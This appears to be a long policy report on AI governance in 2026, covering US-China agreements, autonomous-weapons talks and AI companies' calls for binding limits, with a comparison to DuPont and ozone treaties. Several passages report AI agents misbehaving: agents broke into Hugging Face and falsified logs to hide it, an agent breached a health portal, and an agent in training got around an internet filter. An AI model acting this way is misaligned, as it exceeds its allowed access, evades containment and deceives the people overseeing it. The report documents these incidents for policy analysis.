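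The hardest thing to measure is how much safer an extra month of safety work makes a model. Gan assumes that a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts later risk by almost two thirds, a figure he derived from the AI Futures Project's judgment. Researchers cannot observe the chance of a catastrophe directly, but they can count how often a model breaks out of its test environment or ignores instructions before and after that work.

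## What Washington and Beijing have said and agreed on AI

Neither the United States nor China has accepted a binding limit on its own frontier AI. Their presidents met three times in 2026 and agreed to hold talks on the dangers of AI and to open a channel for warning each other about incidents. American officials say the two presidents also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Meanwhile, each government has tightened its restrictions on what the other can buy.

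### The American position

Vice President JD Vance set out the Trump administration's view at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. About 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's closing statement, but the United States and Britain did not. The statement was not legally binding, so fear of being bound cannot fully explain why the United States refused to sign.

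In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House recommended less regulation, faster construction of data centres and stronger export controls. It also wanted American diplomats to counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that discuss AI rules. It assigned CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks, and it recommended exploring chips that report their location. Inspectors could use such chips to check compliance with a treaty, but the White House wanted them only to enforce export controls.

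That September, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Krauthammer had raised a similar objection to permanent constraints on American power. This position rules out an international inspectorate more clearly than a deal with China, which the two governments could run themselves.

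A year later, President Trump was more concerned with speed. Before Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, he wrote that they would talk a lot about AI, though he preferred to "leave it exactly where it is", according to *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion column in the Indian newspaper The Tribune. He also kept calling the wider alarm about AI a "hoax". He chose a voluntary accord for American companies. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* reports that under it they have agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year.

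### The Chinese position

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan three days after the American plan. In it, China backed the United Nations as the main forum for AI governance and supported shared risk testing and help for poorer countries. Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. India has stayed out of the organization because it distrusts Beijing. The plan set no ceiling on training or computing power, and it encouraged countries to build computing infrastructure faster.

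Chinese officials have described the dangers of frontier AI most explicitly in voluntary guidance. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from a national standards committee, covers models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. The committee asks developers to check safety during training. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that China's binding rules are in a separate document, the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services. These apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. The companies may have to pass a security assessment before launch, and regulators can inspect their training data and algorithms.

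The Interim Measures do not cover a company that trains a powerful model and uses it only in-house. Zhao thinks they may not cover a company that only publishes a model's parameters for download either. The measures therefore do not cap what a Chinese laboratory can build, although they give Beijing a lot of control over what the Chinese public can use.

Xi sounds more cautious about AI than Trump. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the White House on 24 September while Trump resisted curbs. But "human control" is hard to measure, and almost any developer can claim to have it. A Tribune column concludes that Beijing is taking the moral high ground while "conceding nothing on capability".

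Beijing also responded coolly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the American AI industry earlier in September to slow the pace of frontier development. When Reuters asked about his proposal, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied that threat narratives and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance. Zhao reads the reply as an objection to Amodei's framing, not as a position on slowing down. Amodei had combined his proposal with measures to block chip sales to China and stop Chinese companies from copying American models, so Beijing could hardly judge the safety proposal separately from a plan to keep China behind.

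China has not publicly offered to cap its own models or computing power. This resembles its nuclear policy of refusing limits until the stronger powers have made deep cuts. But no American government has offered China an equal cap on AI, so nobody knows how Beijing would respond to one.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials held one round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024 but did not hold a second before President Biden left office. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

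Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng prepared a new attempt at an agreement on AI during about eight hours of talks in New York in September 2026. The White House published the official American text as a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that, under its terms, the two countries would discuss the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" (Trump's preferred name for AI), meet again by November, and set up a channel for incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

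Berkowitz adds that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US government-funded broadcaster VOA that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff to the work.

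Triolo suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

The choice of threshold would strongly affect which incidents had to be reported. During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Triolo's trigger would probably have required Washington to notify Beijing, while Chan's might not have unless the break-in caused serious harm. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal there. Triolo's trigger would not cover that case because the portal was in a third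 country.

An incident report could also reveal what an unreleased model can do. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that how long it lasts depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. The risk of exposure is smaller than with inspectors because the reporting government can decide what to disclose, but that freedom also makes the reports less reliable as evidence of what happened.

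### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to China's official news agency, as relayed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Washington had not yet published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* covered the meeting. The American version comes mostly from interviews and a press briefing.

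Trump told NBC that he and Xi wanted at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, so the quotation may not be exact. But according to an NPR report carried by KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" because super intelligence "may be too super". He did not say what the guardrails would require or when negotiations would begin.

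Two months earlier, Trump had wanted to leave AI where it was, so this was a real change of tone. KJZZ notes that he was under pressure from growing technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. But on the day he met Xi, he said that he opposed strong rules to control AI and would not allow them. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) emphasised his warning that regulation could hamper innovation. Any guardrails he accepts will probably be light.

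Bessent described a more specific agreement on 20 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A rule on all military decisions could affect the automatic guns that American warships have carried for decades to shoot down incoming missiles. A rule on major actions might require only that a general approve an operation before machines choose the targets.

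Bessent did not explain which of these he meant. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, an article on the Czech news site Centrum.cz, raises the question of whether a commander would have to confirm each attack. It also notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting does not mention specific limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

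If Xi did agree to what Bessent described, he went further than in his 2024 agreement with Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. But compliance would be hard to check. Vaynman and Volpe see an advantage in rules on use because other countries can watch for violations. That advantage is missing here, because an air strike looks the same from outside whether an officer or a computer program ordered it.

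### Trade restrictions around the summit

On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best chip Chinese buyers could get with a licence, though few were ordering it. Trump said he would accept selling China no chips at all, but warned that the Chinese would then make their own.

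China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. At the end of November, Beijing announced that exporters would need a licence from 29 December for certain walking robots and their key parts and software. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), from a German investment site, cites a Reuters report that restrictions on some AI and biotechnology products will follow.

Bessent sees no conflict between these restrictions and the Shenzhen agreement. He said that human involvement in military operations had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. This position is consistent for a rule about how AI is used, because both sides can obey such a rule and keep competing. It would not work for a cap on frontier AI, because the American lead would be part of the negotiation.

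| Measure | Legally binding? | Type | Whom it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | No | Rule on use | Both countries |
| Super Intelligence Dialogue, September 2026 | No | Means of communication | Nobody |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | No | Means of communication | Nobody |
| "Guardrails", November 2026 | No | Undefined | Unclear |
| Human involvement in major military actions, November 2026 | No | Rule on use | Both countries, by the American account |
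| American chip controls, November 2026 | Yes, under US law | Capability limit | China, and companies that supply it |
| Chinese robot export controls, from December 2026 | Yes, under Chinese law | Capability limit | Foreign buyers, and Chinese exporters |
| China's Interim Measures | Yes, under Chinese law | Mainly a rule on use | Companies serving the Chinese public |

The capability limits in the table are all one-sided, and the measures that apply equally to both governments are all non-binding.

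### The leaders' declaration

Other governments want much more than a hotline. In September 2026, on the margins of the UN General Assembly, 22 political leaders from the European Union and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, signed "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". According to the Tribune, the call proposes that companies publish safety protocols, with mandatory testing and outside review, and that governments report serious incidents to each other. It also proposes that the UN consider creating a body that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

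Neither the United States nor China signed the declaration at its launch, nor did India, Japan, South Korea or Britain. Signing would not have bound them. But the American absence is unsurprising, because a UN body that verifies compliance is close to what Kratsios had rejected a year earlier. China's absence is harder to explain, because its action plan gave the UN a leading role. Beijing may prefer to promote the organisation it proposed, or it may dislike capability thresholds that could one day restrict Chinese companies.

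The signatories would also give up less than the two countries they hope to persuade. Capability thresholds would first affect American companies, which are based outside the signatory countries. But the signatories have some leverage over those companies if they want to sell to the signatories' citizens, as the European Union has shown with the AI Act.

The Tribune's columnist worries that Washington and Beijing will define "incident" and "capability threshold" between themselves and then present the definitions to everyone else. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in a similar way on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But other countries could at least negotiate over that treaty's text and refuse to sign it, which they could not do with a private understanding between two presidents.

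### The autonomous weapons conference

During the week of the Shenzhen meeting, governments in Geneva were considering binding rules on autonomous weapons, a military use of AI, under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. These weapons can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on new rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

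The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, and its director said that only about a dozen, including the United States, Israel and Russia, were against (Edwards, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, 2026). In October, 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

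But the convention works by consensus, so a single party can block a decision. Diplomats had warned in September that American and Russian opposition made the outcome doubtful (Le Poidevin, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, 2026). After an all-night session, the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). An expert group will recommend whether the accord should be binding.

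Accounts differ on who was most responsible for the lack of a binding agreement. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a small website's summary of a Guardian article, blames Russia for the final collapse. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relies on Reuters, names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the talks' outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, while the International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

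China's long-standing position differs from those of the United States and the seven countries. In 2018 it said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them.

Bessent praised human control of military AI on the day the Geneva conference was scheduled to end. Together with the American position there, this suggests that the Trump administration accepts the principle in some form but does not want a legal duty to follow it. The administration could argue that a promise about major operations is much narrower than a treaty on individual weapons. It may also prefer to deal with China alone, since a treaty between two countries would not need the consent of Russia or any other country.

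### First steps, or the most that rivalry allows

Some analysts see the 2026 agreements as a beginning. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution did not expect a breakthrough in November but told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for more. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the realistic goal was to start a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Zhao suggests that the dialogue could later cover AI in nuclear command systems and critical infrastructure, though neither government has adopted this position.

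Cold War history gives the optimists some support. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months later. But the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened both governments into wanting such agreements, so the hotline may have had little to do with the test ban. The two governments did not agree to limit long-range missiles until 1972.

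Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, is more pessimistic. He thinks the September results may be close to the most the current relationship allows. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. He still sees some value in a dialogue that helps both governments understand the risks. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told The Straits Times after Shenzhen that the meeting would not change America's decision to compete with China, and that "we need not harbour excessive illusions".

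An emergency channel for AI would be of little use if either government refused to answer during a crisis. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

So far, the evidence favours McGuire. The two governments agreed to talk in September and by November had reached, at most, an unwritten rule on military use. Both tightened export controls over the same period. But a few months is a short time, and Trump's offer of joint guardrails goes further than his earlier statements suggested he would.

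These understandings depend heavily on the two presidents. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", but Trump has only two years left in office. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told The Straits Times that Democrats want to push the administration to tighten chip controls once the new Congress takes office in January. Tighter controls might give Beijing less reason to keep cooperating on AI.

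Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December, and the German report lists AI regulation among the expected topics. Washington had long treated the summit mainly as a setting for their meeting, according to *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026). If the two leaders publish a definition of the guardrails or a threshold for reporting incidents, outsiders can judge their conduct against it. Another general statement about human control would strengthen McGuire's case.

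## When dominant firms accept binding limits

Any limit that Washington and Beijing agreed on would restrict companies first. In 2026 the heads of the two leading AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, asked for legal limits on their industry. Similarly, in the 1980s DuPont, the world's largest producer of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, came to support a treaty that cut their production.

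### Why a company may want a law it would not follow alone

A company that delays a product for safety reasons loses the sales it postpones and the customers who go to rivals in the meantime. A law that binds every competitor removes the second loss. Suppose a delay costs a company $1 billion in postponed sales, plus $4 billion in lost customers if nobody else delays. If the company expects the delay to save it $2 billion in accidents and lawsuits, it will refuse to delay alone but support a law that makes everyone delay.

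Regulation can also protect large companies from small ones. A compliance programme that costs $20 million a year takes 0.04% of revenue at a company that earns $50 billion, but half at a start-up that earns $40 million. Legislators can exempt small developers, but a start-up would then face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor.

Some companies hope that obeying a rule will protect them in court. In spring 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI developers from liability for certain disasters, including those that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people. The bill would have protected only developers that had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed it.

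A company that expects regulation anyway may prefer to help write it. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how DuPont's chairman, Irving Shapiro, had a senior colleague work with Congress on a 1976 toxic chemicals law. Shapiro later said the law was much better than it would have been if the industry had fought it to the death.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which are cheap and non-toxic, in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans. By the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed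 a significant threat. Meanwhile it campaigned against regulation, warning that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans.

American consumer companies began to abandon CFC sprays in 1975, and the federal government then banned most of them. European governments rejected this approach, so European producers kept selling CFCs for spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that DuPont and other US producers lost 20% of the world market because of the American ban. The ban also left them with spare factories, which kept the price of CFCs flat in real terms for more than a decade.

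DuPont had spent about $70 million looking for substitutes during this first controversy, in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005). In its *DuPont Position Statement on the Chlorofluorocarbon/Ozone/Greenhouse Issues* (1986), the company wrote that by 1980 it had found alternatives suitable for some uses. But they cost more than CFCs, and customers would not buy them while CFCs remained legal. DuPont stopped funding the research in the early 1980s, when new scientific reports predicted much smaller ozone losses and the Reagan administration showed little interest in further regulation.

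In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following June, two DuPont scientists began to model the effects of growing CFC production and found significant ozone losses in almost every scenario. One of them, Joe Steed, also believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for international limits on CFCs.

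Other producers were slower to change their minds. The French company Atochem opposed a treaty until the end of the negotiations, and some Europeans suspected that DuPont had already made a breakthrough in substitutes. DuPont favoured a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted ten. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which DuPont supported, required countries to halve production by about the end of the century.

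The treaty suited DuPont's business. DuPont earned little from CFCs and expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. At seven times the price and the same profit margin, a company can sell only a seventh as much and earn the same profit. Few competitors had the engineering skill or capital to make the new chemicals, and the price of a refrigerator would hardly change because CFCs were a small part of its cost. But only governments could create a market for the substitutes, by taking the cheaper CFCs off sale.

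DuPont could also profit while CFCs were being phased out. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* reports that DuPont's executives expected supply limits to raise CFC prices. Michael Parr, a DuPont manager, said that companies in this industry "make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

The plan still carried risks. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that when DuPont called for a complete phase-out, key substitutes were at least five years away and Japanese companies were among those developing their own. DuPont spent more than $45 million on substitutes in 1989 alone. It planned to start commercial production of a replacement for one of the main CFCs in 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Taking Steps to Protect Endangered Ozone*.

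### Why DuPont changed its mind

DuPont's own explanation, given by Glas in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, is that its views evolved with the best available evidence. The best support for this is the timing of its reversal in March 1988. Early that month its chairman, Richard Heckert, said that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts in CFC emissions. An international scientific team then found that ozone levels had already fallen by up to 3% over populated parts of the United States and Europe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. Three weeks after Heckert's statement, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Its commercial prospects can hardly have changed enough in that time to explain the reversal.

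Maxwell and Briscoe give more weight to profits and the threat of domestic regulation, though they also consider the political shock of the ozone hole a factor. Some people suspected that DuPont supported a ban because its CFC patents were expiring, but company officials denied that this was the reason.

Researchers and campaigners disagree about what DuPont did. Smith (1998) writes that DuPont lobbied for a quick agreement and then for deeper cuts between 1986 and 1988. In *Du Pont*, the environmental group Greenpeace says the company kept campaigning against effective controls after the treaty was signed. Both accounts can be partly right, because DuPont supported an international limit while resisting a national one. In 1987 it told Congress that no immediate crisis required "unilateral regulation". After the spray-can ban, it had good reason to fear a law that applied only to Americans.

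The most plausible explanation combines these motives. New evidence made some regulation likely, and DuPont saw that it could do well under rules that bound everyone. The company had dropped its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, which suggests that without both pressures it would have kept making CFCs.

AI companies have less to gain from a cap on capabilities than DuPont had from limits on CFCs. DuPont gave up an ageing product for a more profitable one, whereas frontier models are the main product of Anthropic and OpenAI, and a cap would not create a market for a substitute. A rule requiring strong safeguards is a closer parallel, because it would favour a company that already has them.

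### What AI companies have done on their own

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026 it dropped that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. It had decided that it could not stop while its rivals continued. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic may therefore not often have such a lead.

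OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless paused some work that summer, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In August OpenAI announced a two-week halt to part of the training of its latest models, and it held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until 28 August. Anthropic, which had had similar but less severe incidents, suspended outside cyber evaluations and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks.

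OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in training got around a filter on its internet access. This time it stopped most work on its most capable models and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. By late November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI later said that the September pause had a "real competitive cost", and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

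On 30 November, Amodei announced a further delay. Lotz reports that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its behaviour. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. The delay goes further than the February policy seems to require of a company with a narrow lead.

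Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains a new frontier model before using it for research that would make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, so investors did not seem worried. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and the essay also contained other business news.

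Anthropic and OpenAI both voluntarily committed to letting outside evaluators work inside their companies with nearly the same access as employees. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the promise but says neither company has fully kept it, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Coe and Vaynman described the same difficulty between states.

### What the companies want from the law

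Amodei set out his case in three essays. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he complained that legislation moves far more slowly than AI. He proposed that outside experts test the most capable models for dangers from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. A government agency could then block or withdraw a model that posed unacceptable risks. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that his example was the Federal Aviation Administration, which has to approve an aircraft before it carries passengers.

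Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) followed in September. He links the phrase in his title to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from employees of AI companies. He had come to believe that companies must slow down because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and because the Hugging Face break-in had shown that a group of agents could attack targets nobody had assigned them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over much of the internet.

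He proposed placing evaluators inside each company, then setting common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress among companies in democracies, and finally trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He thought an extra year or two for research could greatly reduce the danger. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them.

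The proposals in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) are closer to legislation. Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess the risks before training a new model, submit to outside tests and audits, and admit independent evaluators. Regulators could also stop a company from training or using a model that lacked safeguards to match its abilities. These powers and the 60-to-90-day wait would be conditional capability limits, because the company could proceed once its safeguards were good enough and the wait was over.

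Amodei still considers a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He supports three bills to tighten controls on chip technology. He therefore wants limits that bind his own company and its American competitors equally, and one-sided limits on Chinese companies.

OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, went further in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's third essay. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, because even a system that behaved perfectly might leave people unable to direct their own future. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. For the first threshold, they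 would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing.

OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Inspectors could calculate perplexity with little computation, but the result depends on the text used, and a developer could lower it by training on the test material. Perplexity also does not measure what a model can do with tools. Altman calls the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

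Several competitors supported Amodei's September essay. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. But Musk wrote only "Dario is right", and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he did not endorse any specific policy.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models on its own over safety and security concerns. He took this position even though Meta trails the leaders and a slowdown at the frontier could have helped it catch up, so a company's rank alone does not predict whether it will support a limit.

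Much of the industry's lobbying has opposed binding limits. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill that would have barred companies from releasing models with an unreasonable risk of causing a disaster, and the governor vetoed it. In 2025 Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million and supports candidates who favour light regulation. Some companies have asked Congress to override state AI laws with a single national standard. Amodei opposed a 2025 attempt to block state laws without replacing them.

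### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to letting regulators stop a frontier model. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue and require it to withdraw a model from the European market. But the Act sets no cap on training, and it exempts military uses. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the voluntary code that explains how to comply, while Meta refused.

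California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers, but it does not set the level of safety a company must reach. thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one policy to satisfy the law and kept a separate one for its real decisions.

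New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. The version that legislators first passed would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped this ban and is much closer to California's law.

Illinois has restricted particular uses of AI. Since 2025 it has barred companies from offering therapy by AI alone, and since January 2026 it has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate. These laws do not limit what a developer may build.

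On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

| Measure | Legally binding? | What it requires | Does it cap capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Tests, risk reduction and incident reports | No, but regulators can require withdrawal from the EU market |
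| California's SB 53 | Yes | Published safety policies and incident reports | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | Published safety policies and incident reports | No |
| Illinois laws on therapy and hiring | Yes | Limits on particular uses | No |
| White House accord | No | Internal controls, an audit and a board committee | No |

Congress could go further. Lotz reports growing calls for new restrictions as the balance of power in Washington is about to shift. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum standard that states may exceed in most areas.

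### When Washington stopped Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could restrict a leading company without new legislation. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. The next day its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the government to block dangerous AI, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. Two days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop exporting Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 without a licence.

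Lutnick's order covered every country and every foreign national, including those living in the United States, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone that day. According to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models. Anthropic believed officials had found a way to bypass a safeguard that kept Fable 5 from identifying software flaws. It said the bypass had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

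Anthropic called the order disproportionate. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports the company's argument that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all frontier developers. But the order applied only to Anthropic, so its competitors could keep selling their models. A company has most reason to resist this kind of limit, because it bears the whole burden.

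The order's legal basis was uncertain. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department control exports of emerging technologies, a power that one expert said it had never used. Customers usually reach AI models over the internet, and other experts said export rules do not cover remote access. The order never faced a full legal test because the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing its security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

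For 18 days, the government kept Anthropic, a company worth more than $900 billion, from freely selling its best models. It did not limit what Anthropic could build or make it give up the models. Relations were already bad because Anthropic had refused to let the military use its AI for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. A company in this position may well prefer clear legal procedures to officials' discretion, and Amodei later asked for such procedures in his legislative proposals.

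### Sincere concern or self-interest

Critics of Amodei point to what his company would gain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. He accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should police itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that new rules would crush start-ups that cannot afford to comply, and suggests that the evaluators would not be truly independent.

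The objection about start-ups is weaker against rules that apply only near the frontier, where developers already spend billions, than against rules that might restrict free, downloadable models, which compete with Anthropic's products.

Financial pressure does not clearly favour a slowdown. Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that a company that needs to show investors growth will release products faster, while one short of money may postpone training. He concludes that the need for capital cannot by itself explain the calls for pacing.

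Amodei's record offers some evidence of sincerity. He asked the US Senate for tests and audits of AI models in 2023, when Anthropic was much smaller. Self-interest could explain his position then or now, since a follower may want rules that slow the leader and a leader may want rules that keep others out. But his interest would have to have changed as Anthropic grew, whereas fear of the technology explains his position at both times. He also opposes protection from lawsuits in return for compliance and a weak federal law that overrides stricter state ones, both of which a self-interested company should want.

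The amendments a company requests in private could separate the two explanations more clearly than its chief executive's essays, because legislators can see from them whether it is trying to weaken the rules it praises. Brockman's political spending is hard to reconcile with his November statement unless he has changed his mind or wants strict national rules in place of state ones. The test would be whether OpenAI supports a federal bill with real capability thresholds.

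What a company gives up by restraining itself would also be informative if outsiders could check it. Anthropic says it delayed training by six weeks, but only insiders or evaluators with full access could tell whether it would otherwise have been ready to start in November. It would also help to see what companies do after public attention fades, since DuPont dropped its research on substitutes when pressure eased in the early 1980s.

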